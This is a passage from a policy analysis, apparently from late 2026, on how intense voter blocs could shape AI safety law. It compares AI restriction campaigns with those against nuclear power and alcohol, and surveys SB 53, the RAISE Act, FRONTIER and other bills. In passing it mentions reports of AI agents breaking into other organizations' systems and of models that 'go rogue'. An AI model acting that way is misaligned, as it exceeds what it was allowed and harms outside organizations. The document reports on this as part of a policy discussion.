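| Growth in electricity use | About 7% a year, 1960 to early 1970s | About 3% a year from the late 1970s |
| Generating capacity above peak demand | Mostly 15–20%, 1966–1973 | 30–41%, 1975–1984 |
| Time to plan, license and build a reactor | 6–7 years, late 1960s | 10–11 years by early 1979 |

At 7 percent growth a year, electricity use doubles in about ten years, while at 3 percent it takes more than 23. Utilities that had ordered reactors for 7 percent growth ended up with too many power plants and faced interest rates near 20 percent. Some utilities slowed construction themselves, so intervenors didn't cause all of the delay. Many builders had also started work with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

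Hultman and Koomey conclude that these problems together mattered more than the accident, though they doubt anyone can measure the exact shares. Their evidence is weaker on the role of opponents, who were active well before 1979 and could have contributed to the early cancellations. But a cost increase of up to 10 percent can't explain why utilities abandoned every order placed after 1973. Opponents probably led utilities to cancel some projects that were already in financial trouble.

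The Three Mile Island accident had its largest effect on plants that were already running or under construction. Regulators imposed new safety requirements, and evacuation planning gave local governments a new way to obstruct plants. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that the area around the Shoreham plant could not be safely evacuated. The plant, which cost about $6 billion to build, never entered commercial service. Yet fear of another accident didn't persuade Maine to close its only nuclear plant, which it already depended on. In September 1980, the state voted by about three to two to keep it open.

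### Safer, or only scarcer?

Prohibition made alcohol scarcer for a time but did not make it safer. Sellers whom nobody inspected or taxed replaced legal breweries and licensed bars, and some of their liquor was poisonous.

Campaigns against nuclear power had more mixed results. Cohen's finding implies that hearings mostly delayed reactors rather than improving them. But The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protesters with learning enough engineering and law to challenge officials, and traces the industry's safety culture to that scrutiny. The Three Mile Island accident had a larger effect, because it led to stricter rules and enforcement at plants that stayed open. Hultman and Koomey think some of the new rules were justified, though regulators may have overreached.

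Building fewer nuclear plants had its own dangers, because utilities burned coal and gas instead. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. Their estimate assumes a much larger nuclear fleet than utilities were willing to finance by the late 1970s, so opponents of nuclear power can't be responsible for most of those deaths. Judging a restriction still requires considering what people will use instead.

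### Which campaign does the AI restriction side resemble?

So far the campaign against data centers looks more like the one against nuclear power. Opponents work town by town, and their clearest achievement is to make construction slower and more expensive. They also won 40 of the 41 data center measures in November 2026, with local majorities that nuclear opponents lacked in 1976.

Local campaigns against data centers are weakened by the fact that a data center can serve distant customers, so a company that loses in one town can often build in another. A local ban also doesn't change how developers test their models. If demand for computing keeps growing, obstruction will mostly move construction elsewhere. If demand slows while borrowing is expensive, modest delays could end many projects, as they may have done with nuclear reactors.

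The League's path would suit people who want national rules for AI. Conditions favor it in one respect, because both parties are divided over AI as they were over alcohol. Broadstreet cites research showing that primary voters took candidates' positions on prohibition into account, and newspapers called the candidates "wet" or "dry". Candidates have no such labels for their positions on AI yet. Today's restriction groups disagree about whether to start with extinction, jobs or children, and look more like the older temperance groups that the League overtook. To follow the League, they would have to agree on one test and vote against friendly politicians who failed it.

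An AI accident would help either path, but Three Mile Island suggests it would be more likely to bring stricter rules for existing systems than a majority for shutting them down. It would probably do the most damage to an industry already short of money and customers.

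## Which AI safety measures would intense voters make easier or harder to pass?

Voters who chose candidates based on AI policy would most help pass measures they can see, such as data-center moratoria, liability for developers and outright bans. They would make less difference to audit and incident-reporting requirements, which apply to a few companies and change little that anyone else would notice. If they wanted open access, they could make it very hard to pass licensing requirements for new models or limits on open-weight ones. The state safety laws passed so far mostly require disclosure, and no voting bloc pushed them through.

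### Where the law stood in December 2026

California passed the first state law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

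New York's RAISE Act makes similar demands of large developers, starting in January 2027, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's version would also have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that rule before signing the act in December 2025. Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill by June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

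The industry first sought preemption through a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House put into its budget bill in May 2025. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, a margin that overstated the opposition. Until shortly before the vote, Republican senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a deal on a five-year version. When Blackburn abandoned it, supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a moratorium that would fail, and Cruz himself voted for removal. Leicht notes in *Seductive Salience* that opponents of such moratoria ranged from artists in Nashville to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. They could unite against a moratorium without agreeing on what to do instead.

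Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold money, because a president can't cancel state laws by decree. Six months later, states were still increasingly regulating AI while Congress stalled (Levy 2026, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*).

The main federal bill grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, whose preemption clause would have left in place state laws on how people use a model, Roll Call (2026) reported. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. Under the July text, a company's duties would grow with its size. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

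| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, pass a yearly audit, join a federal register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Retain a federally licensed outside verifier |

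The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. That clause targeted the California, New York and Illinois measures.

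Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it as one of three serious bills now before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the other two also leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government testers inside the companies. Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote FRONTIER, is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

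Anthropic had circulated a weaker draft of its own, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that the draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would make the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft would also have overridden the state frontier laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply of Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, that the text did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Cimino also promised to revise the preemption language.

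The White House opposes heavy regulation but intervenes a good deal. In September, Trump called safety warnings a "hoax" and, on the 29th, signed a voluntary model safety accord with the heads of leading AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). His new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think a licensing law would in effect formalize what the administration already does, as it did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June.

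Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. With everyone voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. That is about a quarter of the party's senators and more than a sixth of its House members. Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light rules, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute.

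Democrats also disagree about procedure. Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. The outgoing Congress could still act, and in October some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill after the election, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

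### Rules that few voters would notice

Disclosure and incident reporting rules place little burden on developers beyond staff time and the embarrassment of admitting a failure. The public would see almost nothing unless a report leaked or an accident followed. The size limits wouldn't affect hobbyists either, because a fast home graphics card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and would need more than 30,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Safety groups support these rules and some developers accept them, so the two groups are likely to argue mainly over which government collects the reports.

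Open-access voters have more reason to object when a disclosure rule has no size limit. California's AB 2013 makes every developer, however small, publish a summary of its training data. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said that the June draft would override AB 2013 and so spare open-source developers and startups. Artists who want to know whether companies trained on their work would probably fight to keep it. They may have more voters behind them than supporters of incident reporting do, because the federal definition of catastrophe leaves out the harms that move most people, such as a chatbot's part in one teenager's suicide, which would fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths.

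Outside audits burden developers more, because someone else judges whether their precautions are good enough. Audit firms would gain a business and a reason to defend the law. Voters would rarely see an audit, but they can easily understand a dispute about who picks the auditor. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote online that if evaluators certify themselves, as in Anthropic's draft, they will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER would license the verifiers and require them to refer an imminent danger to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Companies are likely to resist that most, because government testers would see unreleased models and wouldn't need the companies' fees.

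Compute registration would require companies to report large computing clusters or training runs to the government, at a small cost to the clusters' operators. President Biden ordered a version of this in October 2023, covering very large clusters and training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither the order nor its repeal caused a public stir. A register of industrial clusters is very different from a register of home computers, but opponents could blur the difference, as gun groups did with Nevada's background-check measure. The word "registry" already frightens gun owners, and some of them would probably react the same way to an AI registry.

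### Rules about who may release a model

Licensing lets a regulator refuse permission, so it threatens developers more than any audit. Users would also wait longer for new models. Groups that want to restrict AI favor it, and they can easily explain a drug-style approval process to their supporters. Leading the Future and free-market groups oppose licensing. Large companies may be less hostile than they sound, because they can afford a process that small rivals can't. Small developers would therefore make better spokesmen for the opposition than OpenAI or Google.

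Limits on open-weight models would burden the people who build on them as well as the companies that publish them. Nobody can recall copies of a released model, so FRONTIER's emergency orders could stop a company from distributing one but couldn't stop people from running copies they already have. This is a good argument for testing open-weight models before release. It is also why their developers fear such tests, since officials would have only one chance to block a model's release.

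If limits on open-weight models kept a model from being released, few voters would notice, but developers, researchers and small firms would, and they could explain what they had lost. Closed-model companies might benefit from limits on open competitors, so their support for them is suspect. Voters who want AI restricted have less reason to care about open weights than about jobs or data centers, so an intense minority favoring open access would face little organized opposition except from safety groups and national-security officials.

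### Rules that voters can picture

Liability makes a developer and its insurers pay when a model harms someone, mostly after the harm, and a trial shows the public a specific victim and ends in a verdict. Parents' groups, trial lawyers and state attorneys general have reasons to support it. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, which fits the year's reports of AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems. Developers of open-weight models would probably raise the objection they made to SB 1047, but Congress could meet it by limiting the rule to systems that the developer runs itself.

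Of the measures on this list, data-center moratoria are the most visible to voters and have had the most voter support. Their costs fall on developers, utilities, construction workers and towns that lose tax revenue. Opponents of data centers have also won power over electricity supply. Ruddock reported that Democrats in Georgia took control of the Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996, after utility bills became a campaign theme. A moratorium does little for model safety unless enough states adopt one to make computing scarce.

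A pause on development would hurt investors, employees and users, and rivals abroad might not join it. PauseAI, Sanders and Casar want some version of one, but nearly the whole industry opposes a legal requirement. In September, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the companies want it to, and the pledges may make a law seem less urgent.

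The SAFE AI Act contains a less visible way to get the same result. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, limit both how fast a model's capabilities grow and how many resources go into it. A regulator could use this power to slow the industry without Congress voting for a pause. Many voters who want a pause wouldn't recognize the clause as one, so a legislator who supported it might get no credit from them, although the companies would understand its effect immediately.

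### What would each bloc do to these measures?

The table gives a rough forecast of what would happen if intense voters organized on one side only, on the other side only, or on both. It assumes each bloc is large enough to decide some competitive races, which neither is today.

| Measure | Open-access bloc alone | Restriction bloc alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Little change | Slightly easier | Could still pass |
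| Outside audits | Little change if small developers are exempt | Easier if voters trust the auditor | Could still pass |
| Compute registration | Harder, with a possible ban on registers | Little change | Mostly up to agencies |
| Licensing | Much harder | Easier | Stalled |
| Limits on open weights | Much harder | Slightly easier | Stalled |
| Liability | Harder, with a possible shield | Much easier | Mostly up to courts |
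| Data-center moratoria | Little change | Much easier | Vary by town and state |
| Pause | Harder | Easier, but still unlikely | Stalled |

An open-access bloc could ask for close equivalents of the laws gun owners won, which ban a federal gun registry, shield the gun industry from lawsuits and limit what agencies can spend money on. Congress might forbid any register of computing hardware and protect developers from lawsuits when criminals misuse their published models. A line in a spending bill could stop CAISI from testing open-weight models, and most voters would never hear of it.

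But hobbyists and large companies would want some different things. Someone who runs open models at home gains nothing when OpenAI escapes an audit, and might be interested in the results. Gun owners' and gun makers' interests were more closely aligned, because the makers sold the thing owners wanted to protect. A bloc of open-model users could quite easily support audits of closed models, and exempting small developers might satisfy them.

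Companies may also get some of these protections without a voting bloc. Anthropic's draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that getting a court order against a model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law. A bloc would matter more after a disaster, when legislators would otherwise rush to repeal such a clause.

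Voters who want AI restricted might well push for visible bans at the expense of technical testing, since bans did far better than procedural rules in the November data-center votes. If a group told its members to vote against anyone who accepted less than a ban on superintelligence, a legislator would gain nothing with those members by writing a good audit law.

The AI Policy Institute found that the public as a whole prefers safety standards to bans. A legislator facing a threat from an intense minority that wants a ban could offer testing as a compromise that most other voters would like. California's legislature made this kind of compromise on nuclear power in 1976. On that precedent, even people who would accept only a ban could make a testing law more likely, if there were enough of them to worry a legislator but too few to win.

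A more serious danger is that a popular related issue displaces testing on the agenda. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a vote on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety. By September he was negotiating with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on a bill to prevent catastrophes, but the talks had produced no published text. Committee time is scarce, and a restriction bloc made up mostly of parents and neighbors would presumably want it spent on chatbots and power lines.

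If AI restrictions had intense supporters and intense opponents in about equal numbers, legislators would have little to gain from moving toward either side, as Bouton and colleagues found on abortion. They would vote with their party, so licensing, pauses and open-weight limits would pass only when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency and could get past the filibuster. Rules that burden neither bloc much might still pass. For example, both could accept a rule requiring the five or ten largest developers to report incidents, since it would exempt hobbyists and give restriction groups information they want.

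Executive officials and judges would decide much of the rest, and there are already signs of this. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and the same month Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Democrats have since won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The law firm WilmerHale warned its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they matched what the companies were telling Congress and state attorneys general. An attorney general could treat a broken safety pledge as deception of customers, so the voluntary accord may have some legal force.

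Courts are better at compensating people for past harm than at deciding how to test a new model, which is why Florida's request is unusual. Executive control works fast but gives companies and the public little chance to contest a decision. FRONTIER would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe, with hearings, time limits and an appeal to a court in Washington. If Congress deadlocks, the president will face fewer limits.

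### Which rules would outlast the government that made them?

Executive rules are the easiest to undo. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, and the next president could drop the December 31 auditor deadline by signing an order. Biden's AI Safety Institute survived, but the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and changed its purpose. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have written CAISI into law. That would prevent a future commerce secretary from closing it on their own.

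A federal statute is harder to repeal, because the Senate filibuster can block repeals as well as new laws. But an unfriendly administration can weaken a statute without repealing it. FRONTIER's July text let officials raise its thresholds by rule but not lower them, so an appointee who disliked the act could reduce the number of companies it covered. The text also let state attorneys general who opted in enforce its fines, so enforcement could continue if the Justice Department lost interest.

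Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if a president signed it after July 2027, they would begin under the next administration. A new Congress can also use the Congressional Review Act to cancel, by simple majority, rules that an agency finished late in a president's term, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule. Trump may not want to sign the act, and even if it passed quickly, much of its implementation would fall to whoever wins in 2028.

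Voters and interest groups can protect a law after it passes. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that federal reforms lasted better when they changed what powerful interests wanted. Airline deregulation survived because new carriers and business models grew up around it, but lobbyists soon filled the tax code with exceptions again after the 1986 tax reform. Licensed auditors and insurers could defend AI audit requirements in a similar way. A disclosure law creates fewer defenders because it mainly benefits researchers and officials who read the reports.

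Patashnik's finding also suggests why bans can be fragile. Prohibition destroyed the legal alcohol industry that might have adapted to it. An AI moratorium would leave developers with strong reason to keep fighting it, and few new businesses would emerge to defend it.

Preemption also affects whether rules last, because state laws give some insurance against changes in Washington. If a federal law replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act and was then neglected, the country could have less protection than it has now. Safety lawyers disagree about how much of this risk to accept. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress must take charge because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal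 powers before Congress passed it.

### Should advocates try to keep AI safety out of elections?

Leicht argues against making frontier safety a major political issue. Once an aspect of AI becomes one, he says, its fate depends on the economy and the public mood. Voters will blame AI for unemployment that has other causes, for instance. He thinks frontier safety is unusually unsuited to this because a clumsy rule can backfire. Heavy restrictions on release, for example, could lead companies to use their best models only in-house, where the public has less influence over them. He expects popular pressure to work well for stopping bills, like the 2025 moratorium, but badly for drafting them.

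Leicht advises settling the technical questions quietly, while experts on both sides still agree on a lot. The companies and safety groups both pay for political campaigns, and he thinks they could use that money to encourage politicians to talk about something else. He admits that this delays the public's say, which troubles him, but he argues that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result at the next election.

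SB 53 is the best evidence for his view. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after it became a public battle, then asked a group of academics for advice. SB 53, built largely around the disclosure they recommended, became law within a year. But this quiet process produced the measure that burdens companies least. In New York, private negotiation removed the only rule in the RAISE Act that could have stopped a model release.

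Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) found a similar pattern in fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject, and lost much of that advantage when it became prominent. AI companies have more lobbyists than the safety groups and better access to technical information, so they would probably also do well when voters are not paying attention. Leicht answers that the safety side is well funded and well connected in Washington, unlike the small groups that once took on the tobacco industry. Those advantages may help it draft bills, but it is less clear that they help it get a committee to vote on them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, two months after it arrived, although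 it had three sponsors from each party.

Supporters of mass mobilization can also point to how federal bills changed that fall. In July the leading bill would have overridden state safety laws. By December, after the insiders' warnings, the reports of rogue agents and the election, there were three stronger bills that would leave those laws in place, and one would let a regulator limit the pace of development. The three bills are also detailed, which counts against Leicht's fear that public attention ruins precision. Even some Republicans changed their tone. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee that received FRONTIER, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

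This only modestly supports the case for mobilization, because the rogue agents alarmed officials as well as voters, and the Democrats' victory changed who had to compromise with whom. A strong bill is also easier to write when a veto is likely, since its supporters probably won't have to live with the consequences. The simpler demands of the same period fit Leicht's warning better. He calls an earlier proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez so incoherent that its would-be supporters defended it only as a way to send a message.

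People who think AI could kill everyone within a few years can also answer Leicht that if careful compromise is likely to come too late, volatile politics with some chance of drastic action is worth the risk. Leicht accepts this as reasonable on their terms. For people who expect slower, more ordinary harms, that volatility is mostly a drawback, because it could just as easily produce a bad law or a backlash that benefits the open-access side.

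Advocates who prefer quiet negotiation may still need the popular movement they would like to avoid. Leicht wants them to use the prospect of populist anger to get companies to negotiate, but that threat is weaker if nobody is organizing angry people. Anthropic promised to revise its draft within days of a public outcry, which shows the threat working on a small scale. Most of the people who complained were safety specialists, so an attentive minority was enough without a mass movement.

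Mobilizing Republican voters would help most because of the presidential veto. A movement that grew mainly through unions and progressive groups would add supporters to a House majority that already wants to regulate AI, and might persuade Republican legislators that safety testing was a Democratic cause. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has argued that his party can win in 2028 by offering safeguards that still let the country move fast. If a few thousand primary voters in districts like his asked for such safeguards, they could do more for a testing law than a much larger march in San Francisco.
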